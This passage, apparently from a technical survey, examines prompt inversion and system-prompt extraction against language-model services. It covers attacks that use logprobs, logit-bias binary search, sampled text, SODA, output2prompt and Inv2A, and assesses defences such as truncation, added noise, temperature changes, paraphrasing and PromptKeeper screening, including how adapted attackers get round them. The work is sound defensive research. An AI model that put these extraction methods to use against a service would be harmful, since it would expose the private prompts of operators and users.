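| Top 1,000 | 21.4 | 39 |
| Top 10,000 | 30.7 | 52 |
| All 32,000 | 38.5 | 60 |

The top 1,000 tokens hold 98% of the probability on average, yet removing the others cut the BLEU score by almost half. Keeping only one token gave the same results as keeping ten, which suggests that the inverter did little more than guess common kinds of prompt. Truncation to ten tokens stopped this attack, even though the attacker had adapted to it.

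The results for larger k understate the risk. By the log-ratio argument, D + 1 sufficiently precise logprobs determine the whole hidden state, so for a model with a hidden size of 4,096, the top 10,000 should contain as much information as all 32,000. The older inverter could not exploit this because the surviving tokens differ from prompt to prompt, so the ratios are in different coordinates each time. An attacker with the model's weights can look up the rows of W for the surviving tokens and solve for h. To prevent this, a service must return far fewer logprobs than the hidden size.

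A limit of 20 easily satisfies that condition, because it leaves only 19 ratios to determine thousands of numbers. But even a short list can reveal the subject. Morris and colleagues show the most likely next tokens after a prompt about who painted the *Mona Lisa*, adjusted for how common each token is overall. The list includes "Leon", "Leonard", "Vincent", "Madonna" and "Renaissance". When the researchers gave GPT-4 three examples and the top 100 tokens for a hidden prompt, it recovered no prompts exactly and had a BLEU score of only 6 on Llama-2 Chat, though a current model might do better.

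These truncation tests also covered only one generation step. A service that returns 20 logprobs for each token of a 500-token reply gives the attacker 10,000 logprobs as well as the text. Neither team trained an inverter on this kind of output, so their results do not show how much of the prompt an attacker could recover from it.

*Top-p truncation* keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. In the three-token example, a top-p of 0.8 keeps the first two tokens and changes their probabilities from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.625 and 0.375. The log-ratio between them is still 0.511, so all the protection comes from removing tokens.

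Morris and colleagues found that the inverter needed almost the whole distribution under top-p as well, but they did not retrain it for this test. Top-p's protection also varies between prompts, because it keeps more tokens when many continuations are plausible. With either kind of truncation, a defender should check that it applies to the reported logprobs. If a service truncates only the distribution it samples from, the text changes but the full logprobs still leak as much as before.

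### Changing the temperature

Morris and colleagues also varied the temperature of the probabilities given to their inverter. Recovery was best at a temperature of 1 and fell as the temperature moved in either direction. However, the inverter had been trained only on distributions at a temperature of 1, so this result doesn't show that changing the temperature would defend against an inverter trained on other temperatures.

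An attacker who knows the temperature can undo its effect, because dividing every logit by the temperature divides every log-ratio by the same number. At a temperature of 2, the two log-ratios in the example fall from 0.916 and 0.405 to 0.458 and 0.203, and multiplying by 2 restores them. If the service keeps the temperature secret, the attacker has only one unknown number to deal with, and can try a range of values or train an inverter on several temperatures. Changing the temperature is a fixed, reversible change, like the trained modules that failed to protect hidden states against a fresh attacker.

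Changing the temperature removes information only near the extremes. At a temperature of 0, the published distribution gives one token a probability of 1 and all the others 0. At a very high temperature, the probabilities become so similar that rounding the published numbers removes the differences between them. In both cases, the probabilities are also useless to customers.

### Returning samples instead of probabilities

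A service can also withhold probabilities and return only text. If it samples its replies, an attacker can estimate the probabilities by sending the same request many times and counting how often each token comes first. If a token comes first in 3,000 of 10,000 replies, its probability is about 30%, with a standard error of about half a percentage point. The attacker needs fewer requests if the interface can return several replies to each one. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main developer interfaces, gives a maximum of 128 replies per request.

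Counting works badly for rare tokens, which give the inverters much of their information. A token with a probability of one in a million appears on average once in a million replies. Morris and colleagues simulated an interface and found that a more systematic method, which uses logit bias, produced useful probabilities from fewer queries than counting did.

At a temperature of 0, the reply does not vary, so an attacker cannot estimate token probabilities by counting tokens across repeated replies. Morris and colleagues conclude that the only foolproof protection is to return only text and set the temperature to 0. Even then, an inverter trained on text can recover the prompt, and the systematic method still works if the service offers logit bias.

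### Withdrawing logit bias

*Logit bias* is a setting that lets a caller add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. Developers use it to ban words or make them more likely. It also lets an attacker measure the probability of any token, however rare.

Suppose three tokens have hidden logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the service always returns the likeliest token. The attacker adds a bias to the second token. A bias of 0.9 doesn't change the reply, but a bias of 1.1 makes the service return the second token, so the gap between the first two logits is about 1. Repeating this with the third token gives a gap of 2 between the first and third logits. The softmax turns these gaps into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Morris and colleagues find each gap by binary search, which halves the range of possible values with every query.

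Random sampling does not prevent this kind of measurement. A bias of 13.8 raises a one-in-a-million token to a probability of about 50%, which an attacker can estimate by counting how often the token appears. About 400 replies are enough to estimate the logarithm of its odds to within about 0.1, and subtracting the bias gives the original log-odds.

If the service also returns a few logprobs, and these include the effect of the bias, the attack becomes much faster. For example, three tokens might have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with the service revealing only the top two. The attacker first queries without a bias and learns that the leading token has a probability of 0.5. They then make one extra query, adding ln 10, or about 2.3, to the third token's logit, which multiplies its weight by 10. The service now returns 0.714 for the third token and 0.179 for the first, a ratio of 4.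 Dividing by 10 to remove the bias gives 0.4, so the third token's hidden probability is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Finlayson and colleagues apply this idea to services that return the top k tokens. The most likely unbiased token takes one place in the list, so each request reveals k − 1 new probabilities. They estimate the cost for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo with a vocabulary of 100,000 and five logprobs per request. The table applies their formulas to one generation step.

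| What the service offers | Requests for all 100,000 tokens | Requests for 4,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias and text at temperature 0 | 2.7 million | 124,000 |
| Logit bias and the top five logprobs | 25,000 | 1,150 |

The first row is based on a maximum bias of 100 and a precision of one millionth, which takes 27 halvings per token. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that the whole vocabulary takes 800,000 requests, apparently because they used a base-10 logarithm where binary search needs base 2. At the 2024 prices they used, the 25,000 requests in the second row would cost about 12 cents.

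The low-dimensional structure of the outputs also helps an attacker fill in missing probabilities. The attacker first collects D independent full distributions from the model, using any prompts, and can then calculate the rest of a new distribution from about D of its probabilities. The collection contains no information about a particular prompt, but the attacker needs to make it only once and can share it with others.

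Removing logit bias stops these methods. Nazir and colleagues say it would block PILS but would also take away a feature that customers use. An attacker would then have only the top few logprobs, if the service returns them, or the frequencies of sampled tokens.

### Adding noise to the logprobs

Some customers need logprobs, so a service might still return them but add random noise. Suppose it adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every logprob and draws new noise for each request. The log-ratio between the first two tokens in the example is 0.511. The noise in that ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the two tokens appear in the wrong order in nearly a quarter of responses.

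An attacker who can repeat the request will average the answers. The true logprob is the same each time, while the errors are sometimes positive and sometimes negative and partly cancel. The standard deviation of the average over n independent answers is

0.5 / √n

After 100 repeats, the error in the attacker's estimate is 0.05. If the noise is doubled, the attacker needs four times as many repeats to reach the same error, but every honest customer who asks once gets twice the error.

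Finlayson and colleagues encountered an accidental version of this defence when OpenAI's interface returned slightly different probabilities for identical requests. They suggest that copies of the model on different hardware could be responsible. Instead of averaging the answers, they sorted them by the version of the distribution they came from. To identify the version, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased and measured the gap between their logprobs. The variation did not prevent the attack, but they estimate that with four versions, recovering a full distribution takes 133,000 requests instead of 25,000.

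A single noisy answer may reveal more than the noise level suggests. If a service returns all 32,000 logprobs of a model with a hidden size of 4,096, the true values must lie in the model's image (the set of outputs it can produce), but independent noise is spread across all 32,000 dimensions. An attacker who knows the image can find the point in it closest to the noisy answer. Only about 4,096/32,000 of the noise variance remains, so a typical error falls from 0.5 to about 0.18 without repeated queries. This filter doesn't work on a list of 20 logprobs, so noise with truncation protects better than noise alone.

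A service can prevent simple averaging by calculating the noise from the request and a secret key, so that identical requests always receive identical noise. A hundred repeats then reveal no more than one. How well this works depends on what determines the noise:

- If only the hidden system prompt determines it, every answer contains the same error. The attacker can ask two different questions and subtract one set of logprobs from the other, which cancels the noise and leaves a clean difference for an inverter to read.
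- If the user's message also determines it, the attacker can reword the question. Each version has a different true distribution, so plain averaging fails, but an inverter that reads many answers can still combine what they reveal about the one system prompt.
- If the logit bias settings also determine it, the attacker can make a tiny change to the bias of an irrelevant token. This produces new noise on almost the same distribution, and averaging works again.

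Noise fixed in this way resists averaging only if the attacker cannot get new noise for the same distribution. It also gives customers the same error every time, so they cannot average it away either.

If an attacker sees the output for a user's prompt only once, fixed noise and fresh noise protect the prompt equally, because the attacker cannot repeat the request. The attacker can still train an inverter on examples with the same kind of noise. Neither Morris and colleagues nor Nazir and colleagues tested logprobs with added random noise, so their results do not show how much noise would be enough.

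### What providers restrict, and why

The best-documented restrictions on logprobs came from concern about model theft rather than prompt theft. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) sent random prompts to a model and collected its logits. Once they had as many linearly independent outputs as the hidden state has dimensions, every further output was a linear combination of earlier ones, so counting the independent outputs revealed the hidden size. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model used as a test, the count was 2,048, which is correct.

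The same outputs also reveal the matrix W, up to a linear transformation. Carlini and colleagues extracted it from two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and estimated that extracting it from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. No production service they knew of published full logits, so they reconstructed the logits using logit bias and the top few logprobs. At the time, OpenAI's interface allowed a bias on up to 300 tokens.

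Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about their attack before publishing it, and OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive. This is clear evidence that research on model theft led to restrictions. The restrictions can also protect prompts, because prompt inversion can use the same reconstructed logprobs. But Nazir and colleagues reported in 2025 that while some providers had withdrawn logit bias, others still offered it.

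In 2026, OpenAI's reference page still describes both logprobs and logit bias. A caller can request up to 20 top logprobs for each token and set a bias between −100 and 100, although support varies by model. The entry for logit bias does not specify whether the reported logprobs include the bias. If they don't, the fast method with 1,150 requests fails, and the attacker has to use binary search or counting.

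OpenAI's newest models are more restrictive. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says that requests must omit logprobs, temperature and top-p unless "reasoning effort", which controls how much reasoning the model does before it replies, is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so they do not return logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, so they may return logprobs when it is selected. The guide does not explain the restriction or connect it to prompt inversion or model theft. It also does not list logit bias among the settings to remove, so it is unclear whether reasoning models accept it.

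A service may not behave as its documentation says. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported that GPT-5.1 returned up to five top logprobs, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 produced a server error when asked for more than one. Another user later reported getting 20 from GPT-5.4. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user reported that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted logit bias and temperature but would not return logprobs. OpenAI has since announced the end of that model, but other services are worth testing for the same combination, because it allows the binary search even when the service shows no probabilities. These are individual users' reports, and the behaviour they describe may have changed.

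A company that builds a product on a hosted model can usually control what its customers see, whatever the model provider allows. If the company's software returns only text and ignores any logit bias or temperature that a customer sends, the methods in this section have little data to use. The risk is greatest when a company gives customers a full developer interface and adds a hidden system prompt to their requests, or when it runs an open-weight model on server software that returns logprobs on request. In either case, the company should request logprobs from its own service and check what comes back.

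## Recovering prompts from generated text

A service that withholds its probabilities can still reveal information about a hidden prompt, because its replies depend on that prompt. In 2023, Morris and colleagues called text-only output at a temperature of 0 the only foolproof protection against their attack, but later attacks have recovered more from text than their inverter did.

### Searching for the prompt at temperature 0

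*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim most directly. Its algorithm, SODA, searches for an input that would make the target model write exactly the observed text. It needs the model's weights but no training data. Trying every input is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 127 trillion three-token inputs.

SODA scores a candidate input x′ against the observed reply y with the penalty

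Φ = Σᵢ [ maxₐ p(a | x′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − p(yᵢ | x′, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ]

At each position i, this is the gap between the probability of the likeliest token and that of the token that actually appeared. If a candidate makes "cat" the likeliest next word at 50%, but the reply has "dog", which it gives 30%, that position adds 0.2. The penalty is zero only when the candidate would produce the whole reply at temperature 0. The search then works as follows:

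1. It fills each position of the unknown input with an equal blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary.
2. It runs the model on these blends and calculates which changes to the weights would lower the penalty.
3. It adjusts the weights, pulls them slightly back towards an equal blend, and periodically resets the search so that it doesn't get stuck.
4. After each step, it takes the highest-weighted token at every position and checks whether that text has a penalty of zero.

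The main test used TinyStories-33M, a model with 33 million parameters trained on children's stories, and random inputs of one to ten tokens. SODA recovered 3.6% of the inputs exactly from 25 tokens of text, compared with 79.5% from the full logits for a single output token. Withholding the logits therefore greatly reduced exact recovery but did not prevent it entirely.

A smaller experiment, on inputs of at most three tokens, shows why recovery from text fails.

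| Tokens of text in the reply | Inputs recovered exactly | Reported matches that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 98% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 49% |
| 25 | 14.8% | 15% |
| 50 | 16.5% | 0% |
| 100 | 16.7% | 0% |

With very short replies, SODA usually found an input that produced the right text but was not the original. With 50-token replies, every match it found was the original. This suggests that the longer replies contained enough information to identify the input, and that SODA failed on the other 83% because of weaknesses in its search. A better search could therefore recover more than 16.7% of inputs from the same text.

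In the same experiment, exact recovery rose from 16.7% to 69% when SODA received the highest logit at each of 100 steps, and to 87.5% when it received the top five. A service that returns short lists of logprobs with a long reply may therefore reveal much more than the tests on a single truncated list suggested, at least when the input is tiny and the attacker has the model's weights.

Random inputs are also hard to recover, because the attacker cannot guess their likely content. Skapars and colleagues trained a small T5 inverter on 25-token replies and tested it on inputs of up to ten tokens. It recovered 0.5% of random inputs but 29.4% of snippets from children's stories, after training on the same kind of text. Some of those snippets are easily guessed stock phrases, but most real prompts are also more predictable than random tokens.

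### Learning what people usually ask

Zhang and colleagues built their inverter, *output2prompt*, to use that predictability. It is a T5 model that predicts a prompt from the target model's ordinary replies, without needing the target's weights or probabilities. Suhail and colleagues report that it was trained on 30,000 prompts from Morris and colleagues' collection and uses about 64 replies per prompt.

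Several replies help because each can reveal a different part of the prompt. One answer from the tutoring service might show its tone, and another its rule about hints. A T5 encoder compares every token with every other, so encoding 64 replies of 100 tokens each together would take about 41 million comparisons. Output2prompt encodes each reply separately and joins the results, which reduces the number of comparisons to 640,000. Zhang and colleagues found that comparing tokens across replies added little.

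Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Prompt Inversion*, attacked GPT-4 using one reply per prompt. They also started with T5 and trained it on pairs of replies and prompts. They then added reinforcement learning, in which the inverter writes a complete prompt and receives a reward based on its BLEU score B, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

R = B if B > 0.5, and R = −(1 − B) otherwise

A reconstruction with a BLEU score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, while one with a score of 0.4 gets −0.6. This sharp change at 0.5 trains the inverter to avoid poor reconstructions.

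Most of the inverter's accuracy came from ordinary training, and reinforcement learning made little difference to the scores. It raised BLEU from 58.9 to 59.3 on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of 52,000 instructions with GPT-4's replies, and from 58.7 to 62.7 on RetrievalQA, which has only 1,271 questions. The researchers argue that the reconstructions improved more than the scores reflect. In one case, the hidden prompt asked for a sentence about the effect of advertising on the 2008 election cycle. Before reinforcement learning, the inverter guessed a request to use the words "advocacy" and "cons" in a sentence. Afterwards, it guessed a request for a sentence on the role of advertising in that election. The selected examples are too few to establish how often this happens.

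In another example, a user asked GPT-4 to improve the sentence "He was always helpful", and it replied with "He consistently demonstrated a helpful nature." GPT-3.5, which had no training for prompt inversion, guessed that the prompt was a question about whether he always showed a helpful nature. The trained inverter recovered a request to edit "He was always very helpful" and make it more concise. Alpaca contains many editing instructions, so the trained inverter could recognise an edited sentence.

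### Training on reversed text

Suhail and colleagues use *previous-token prediction* to reduce an attacker's need for a large collection of realistic prompts. They train a new model from random weights on text that the target generates from each token in its vocabulary. They first reverse the order of the tokens, so "cats like fish" becomes "fish like cats". By learning to predict the next token of the reversed text, the model learns to predict the previous token of the original. To attack a reply, they feed it in backwards and let the model continue into the prompt.

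The attacker needs the text the target model generates and, for exact recovery, its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A short second round of training on real prompts teaches the inverter what prompts look like. Suhail and colleagues used 400 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and GPT models. They generated the replies with the target model and tested the inverter on another 100 prompts.

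On the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B, the method reached a BLEU score of 63 from a single reply, while output2prompt scored 41 after training on the same 400 prompts and 30,000 others. Output2prompt did slightly better on meaning, with a cosine similarity of 89 against 86. Suhail and colleagues report an exact match of about 65% for their method, but this figure probably counts matching tokens, not whole prompts.

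The 400 real prompts contribute much more than formatting, because the inverter learns from them what this group of users tends to ask. When Suhail and colleagues replaced them with 30,000 prompts from another collection, BLEU on ShareGPT fell from 63 to 26. This drop contradicts their view that the real prompts mainly improve the formatting. Their inverter did fail to learn from the 400 prompts alone, which supports their other claim, that it learns the inversion itself from the reversed text.

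### Using the target model as the decoder

Ye and colleagues, a separate team from the one that attacked GPT-4, start from the idea that a model able to turn prompts into replies already contains much of what is needed to go the other way. Simply giving a reply back to the model doesn't work, though. When they tried this with GPT-2, BLEU was below 5. Their method, *Inv2A*, adds a small trained encoder in front of the unchanged target model:

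1. A T5 encoder reads the reply.
2. A further layer converts the encoder's vectors to the form that the target model uses for its own token embeddings.
3. The target model receives these vectors together with the embeddings of the reply itself.
4. The target model writes the reconstructed prompt.

Training begins by teaching the encoder to give similar vectors to different replies from the same prompt. For a reply y, another reply y⁺ from the same prompt, and a pool of replies y′ that includes replies to other prompts, the loss is

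L = −log [ exp(s(y, y⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(s(y, y′)/τ) ]

where s is the similarity of two replies' vectors and τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. Suppose τ is 1 and the pool holds y⁺ and two unrelated replies. If all three similarities are 0, the loss is 1.10. If the similarity to y⁺ rises to 2, the loss falls to 0.24. The encoder thus learns to ignore differences that come only from random sampling. The researchers then train the encoder and the conversion layer on pairs of replies and prompts. Inv2A matched output2prompt with 20 to 30% of the training data.

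The paper assumes that the attacker has the target's weights, but one of its experiments suggests that this matters little. Replacing the target model with Qwen2 as the decoder lowered BLEU only from 35.2 to 33.4, and exact match from 6.65% to 6.55%. An attacker who can collect replies from a closed model might therefore do nearly as well with any good open model as the decoder. The result also weakens the claim that the attack works because of the target's internal structure.

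The main tests used Llama-2 7B Chat. For user prompts, each attack used one reply, and scores were averaged over eight datasets. For system prompts, Inv2A and output2prompt used eight replies, each to a different question. The judge was again GPT-4o.

| Attack | User prompts: BLEU | Exact match | Judge | System prompts: BLEU | Exact match | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with four examples | 27 | 4.3% | 65 | 11 | 0% | 73 |
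| Output2prompt | 35 | 4.0% | 59 | 21 | 0% | 79 |
| Inv2A | 42 | 10.4% | 74 | 24 | 0.4% | 94 |

Inv2A's average exact-recovery rate of 10.4% depends heavily on one dataset. It recovered 44% of prompts exactly from ArXiv Math, a set of mathematics questions, but an average of 5.6% from the other seven datasets. Many of the mathematics prompts seem to share an opening sentence that describes the model as an expert in mathematics. That would explain why an older inverter, which reads probabilities, had a BLEU of 63.5 on this dataset even though the judge accepted fewer than 1% of its reconstructions.

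The target model may also have seen the test prompts. Before the attack, Ye and colleagues trained Llama-2 further on 50,000 examples from each dataset so that it would follow the prompts better. The published name of the ArXiv Math set suggests it has about 50,000 entries in all, so this training probably included most of the prompts that Inv2A later had to recover. The exact-match rate could be lower on a model that has never seen them.

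These results are also relevant to the 2023 claim about temperature. Inv2A did slightly better on replies sampled at a temperature of 0.5 than at 2, so lowering the temperature did not protect a prompt from an attacker who reads the text.

### Attacks that need no trained inverter

*DORY* (Gao and colleagues, 2024) asks a language model to recover the prompt and uses the model's uncertainty to remove misleading material from its guesses. Ye and colleagues report that DORY does poorly on long, complex prompts. Measuring uncertainty can require the model's output probabilities, and Skapars and colleagues list DORY among the methods that assume access to some of them. A service that returns only text may therefore block part of this attack.

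*Reverse prompt engineering*, by Li and Klabjan (2025), needs only a model's text output. It uses a strong language model to propose prompts that could have produced that output, then refines them with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the candidates that lead to the most similar output and varies them to make new ones.

In tests by Suhail and colleagues on Qwen3-0.6B, this search found prompts with a BLEU score of only 2 and a cosine similarity of 65 to the originals. Those prompts still produced replies close in meaning to the original ones, so the search might be good enough for copying an app, though not for finding out what a patient typed.

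Whether trained or untrained attacks are stronger varies between studies. Ye and colleagues, targeting Llama-2, found that the trained attack output2prompt beat the untrained GPT-3.5 attack on Alpaca prompts, with BLEU scores of 35 and 21. Ye, Zhu and colleagues found the reverse on the same type of prompt when the target was GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 scoring 33 and output2prompt 26. Both groups ran these attacks as baselines for their own, so neither result shows the best that either attack could do.

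### What the gap means for a system prompt

Inv2A recovered two of the 500 test system prompts word for word, an exact match of 0.4%. GPT-4o, used as the judge, gave it a score of 94, rating almost all of the other reconstructions as likely to behave much like the originals. The two scores could be used to support opposite conclusions about whether a system prompt is safe.

One of the published examples is a prompt for "Senior Companion", a chatbot for older people. Inv2A recovered the name, the audience, the friendly and simple style, the aim of giving comfort, and the idea of reminiscing. It missed the instruction to give gentle reminders about appointments and medication, and added one to discuss current events. A competitor could build a similar chatbot from this reconstruction, but would have to discover the reminders some other way.

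The judge probably overstates how closely the two prompts match, since it also accepted 73% of GPT-4o's guesses from four examples, which had a BLEU of just 11. Exact match, in contrast, counts a near-perfect copy as a failure.

What matters is therefore which part of the prompt the company wants to hide:

- *The app's purpose, tone and range of topics.* Eight ordinary answers were usually enough to recover these in the test, so a company should assume that a determined user can work them out.
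- *The exact wording.* Inv2A rarely recovered it. This protects a company that worries about somebody publishing its prompt, but not one that worries about somebody building a copy.
- *A rule that applies only in rare situations.* The tutor's rule about hints, for example, may leave no trace in eight ordinary answers. An attacker who suspects that it exists can ask more questions, and the test did not measure how much this would reveal.

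Real system prompts may also be harder to recover than these synthetic ones, which repeat the app's name and purpose in similar phrases. A developer's prompt might instead list many exceptions, formats and instructions for using tools.

### Names, numbers and long prompts

Text-based attacks recover a detail most easily when the reply repeats it. One ShareGPT user asked for steps to create a Pinterest advertising campaign for a brand called Semilac. The reply mentioned Semilac, and the inverter of Suhail and colleagues recovered the request word for word, but added a question the user had not asked. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a request for a database query specified a user number above 5 and an age of at least 18. Inv2A also recovered both of these details, probably because the query in the reply had to contain them. But when a request asked for a list of ten items for an emergency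 kit, Inv2A recovered only a request to "list the items".

Details that the reply doesn't repeat are much harder to recover. Skapars and colleagues ran SODA on 5,000 synthetic messages containing personal information, each 15 to 24 tokens long. Even with access to logits, it recovered only 139 of about 20,000 private tokens (0.7%) and no complete message. Nine of those tokens came from passwords, but a password usually consists of several tokens. With this method, an attacker would probably learn nothing private from one output, but might collect thousands of fragments from a million stored outputs, without always knowing which were correct.

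Longer prompts are harder to recover for every method with published results by length. With full logits, SODA recovered every one-token input to TinyStories-33M but only 14% of ten-token inputs. On the smallest GPT-2 model, it recovered 0.2% of ten-token inputs. Inv2A's BLEU also tended to fall as prompts grew. Only 0.4% of its user prompts had around 120 words, so the results give little evidence about prompts as long as a whole medical history pasted into a chatbot. Two of the lowest exact-match rates, 0.4% and about 1%, came from Self-Instruct and WizardLM, whose prompts often add conditions about reasoning or format to the main question.

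A very short answer can fit several prompts. For example, "2" answers both "3-1" and "1+1", so no inverter, however good, can determine from that answer which one the user typed.

A reconstruction can also be fluent and wrong. In one of Suhail and colleagues' examples, a user asked whether it was appropriate to coordinate prices with competitors, a question that could be evidence of an illegal arrangement. The inverter produced a question about "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier". An investigator who trusted it would have missed the subject and suspected the user of something else. In another case, the inverter generated seven possible prompts for one reply, and one was exactly right. An attacker would not know which, but could run each through the model and compare the new replies with the original.

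### Unfamiliar prompts and newer models

Trained attacks lose accuracy when the prompts or the target model change. The T5 inverter recovered 29.4% of snippets from children's stories, but only 8.9% when Skapars and colleagues trained it on Reddit comments instead. Previous-token prediction reached a BLEU of 63 on replies from the Qwen model it was built for, and 17 on replies from Llama-2 7B Chat. Cosine similarity fell only from 86 to 84, so the inverter may still have found the general subject.

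Inv2A transferred better within a model family. Ye and colleagues attached the encoder to other models without retraining it, then tried to recover the eight sets of user prompts from those models' replies. BLEU was 40 on Llama-2 13B, 29 on Llama 3 8B and 27 on Qwen2 7B. On Anthropic HH, which differed from the training prompts, Inv2A scored 30 on Llama-2 13B and 11 on Qwen2. GPT-4o with four examples scored 30 and 10, so the trained attack had almost no advantage over prompting a good general model on unfamiliar prompts.

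Most of the strongest results come from models that were small or old by 2026. SODA's largest target had 3 billion parameters, and Inv2A's main target dates from 2023. Previous-token prediction got its best scores on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The commercial models attacked were GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o. Ye, Zhu and colleagues attacked Claude 3 Haiku with an inverter trained on GPT-4's replies and report that it recovered nearly all the main keywords. Suhail and colleagues attacked GPT-4o with an inverter trained on Qwen and found that it often kept the prompt's meaning but lost much of the wording. None of these papers tests a frontier model released in 2026.

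It is hard to predict how easily a newer model can be inverted. Suhail and colleagues found the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B easier to invert than the base version, with a BLEU of 63 against 41, which suggests that a model that follows instructions closely may reveal more about them. Nazir and colleagues found Llama 3 harder to invert than Llama-2 and suspected the reverse. Newer models can write longer replies, which give the attacker more evidence, and many do much of their reasoning in text that the user never sees. Attackers have newer models too, so anyone assessing a current service should repeat the four-example test with the best model available.

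## Altering or screening generated text

A provider that returns only text can still try to protect a hidden prompt. It can alter the text by sampling more randomly, rewriting replies or adding noise inside the model. It can also screen the conversation and block or replace answers that would reveal the prompt.

### Sampling more randomly

Ye and colleagues tested whether raising the sampling temperature protects a prompt from an attacker who sees one reply. They used output2prompt and their own attack, Inv2A, which puts a trained encoder in front of the target model.

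| Sampling temperature | Output2prompt: BLEU | Inv2A: BLEU | Inv2A: exact match | Inv2A: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.6 | 35.4 | 6.90% | 66 |
| 1 | 29.1 | 34.8 | 6.95% | 67 |
| 2 | 24.5 | 30.1 | 4.55% | 58 |

Quadrupling the temperature to 2 reduced Inv2A's BLEU score by only about 15%. Inv2A had been trained on replies sampled at a temperature of 1.5, so replies sampled at 2 were not very different from its training data. The sampler also chose from at most the 50 most likely tokens at each step, which ruled out the least likely tokens at any temperature. Ye and colleagues report that inversion accuracy falls severely above a temperature of 2, but the replies then differ drastically from their normal form, so legitimate users get worse replies too.

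More randomness may even help an attacker who can collect many replies, as when the target is a system prompt. It helped in tests by Zhang and colleagues, which used 64 replies per prompt.

### Rewriting the reply

A provider could also paraphrase each reply, or replace some of its words with synonyms, before sending it. When Ye and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, Inv2A still outperformed output2prompt. This result only compares the two attacks, so synonyms may still give some protection.

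Altering the text disrupts an untrained attack more than a trained one. When the researchers fed GPT-2's replies straight back to it, replacing or swapping words made the original prompt much harder to predict. A provider that tested a paraphraser only against this kind of attack would overestimate how well the paraphraser protects prompts.

Inv2A has an optional step for when a recovered prompt explains the reply poorly. The attacker has the model reword the reply three times, inverts each version, and keeps the candidate prompt that makes the original reply most likely. One round raised BLEU from 35.2 to 36.0 and the judge's score from 66 to 69. A provider's paraphraser would hide the original reply, so the attacker could not choose between candidates this way. Still, the result suggests that reworded text contains enough information for inversion.

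Ye and colleagues do not report retraining the inverter on paraphrased replies, so their test covers only an attack that was not adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew about the defence could run the target model on their own prompts, paraphrase its replies with a similar tool and train on the results. Inv2A is already trained in a similar way, on differently worded replies to the same prompt. This attacker would probably recover more than the published test suggests.

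Paraphrasing also has to keep the facts the user needs, so a useful paraphrase of the reply about Semilac would probably still name the brand.

### Adding noise inside the model

Ye and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the first layer of Llama-2 as it generated replies. This reduced recovery more than random sampling did, but it damaged the replies. The best balance came from noise with a standard deviation of 0.025 in the layer's feed-forward network, which lowered the BLEU score of the model's own output by about 8%.

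Ye and colleagues chose the first layer for the noise because, when the target model acts as Inv2A's decoder, its early layers contain the most information from the encoder. However, an attacker with public weights can decode with a clean copy of the model. The noise then hinders the attack only by changing the text, and an inverter trained on text from a noisy copy might regain some accuracy. Ye and colleagues call their work on defences preliminary and do not report retraining an inverter this way.

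A small, fixed change to the model may give no protection. Using an encoder trained on the ordinary Llama-2 model, Inv2A still reached a BLEU of 36 against a version compressed by rounding its weights to 4 bits.

### How PromptKeeper screens an answer

Screening leaves most replies alone and acts only on answers that seem to leak the prompt. A simple screen refuses any answer that shares a run of words with the system prompt, but an attacker can get around it by asking for a French translation. Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, describe a screen that instead uses the probability of the answer given the prompt. It works as follows:

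1. Before launching the service, the provider collects two sets of answers. The model writes one set without the system prompt. It writes the other with the system prompt in place, in response to queries that make it repeat the prompt in different languages.
2. The provider calculates each answer's mean log-likelihood, M, which measures how predictable the answer is when the model has the system prompt. For an answer with tokens r₁ to rₙ, M = (1/n) Σ log p(rᵢ | system prompt, query, r₁…rᵢ₋₁).
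3. It fits a bell curve to the M values of each set.
4. For each new answer, it calculates the ratio Λ, which is the height of the "leak" curve at that answer's M divided by the height of the "no leak" curve.
5. If Λ is below a threshold c, the provider sends the answer. Otherwise, it discards the answer and has the model write another with a *dummy prompt*, which has the same length and language as the real one but contains only general instructions.

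An answer that recites the prompt should be easy to predict from the prompt, so its M should be high. The model already calculates the probabilities as it writes, so an answer that passes the screen needs no extra run of the model.

The provider sets the threshold by choosing an error rate, α. Jiang and colleagues treat "this answer leaks" as the default assumption, so α, which they set to 5%, is the share of leaking answers that the test wrongly lets through. The share of harmless answers that the test wrongly rejects depends on how far apart the two curves are.

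Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 0.1, with the leaking answers centred on −0.4 and the harmless ones on −0.8. To let through only 5% of leaking answers, the provider puts the cut-off at about −0.56, which rejects 1% of harmless answers. If the harmless answers were centred on −0.6, the same cut-off would reject 36% of them.

PromptKeeper needs the model's token probabilities, so a company that rents a closed model may be unable to use it. It also needs new curves for each system prompt, which is slow if the software assembles a different prompt for every query.

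### PromptKeeper against extraction and inversion

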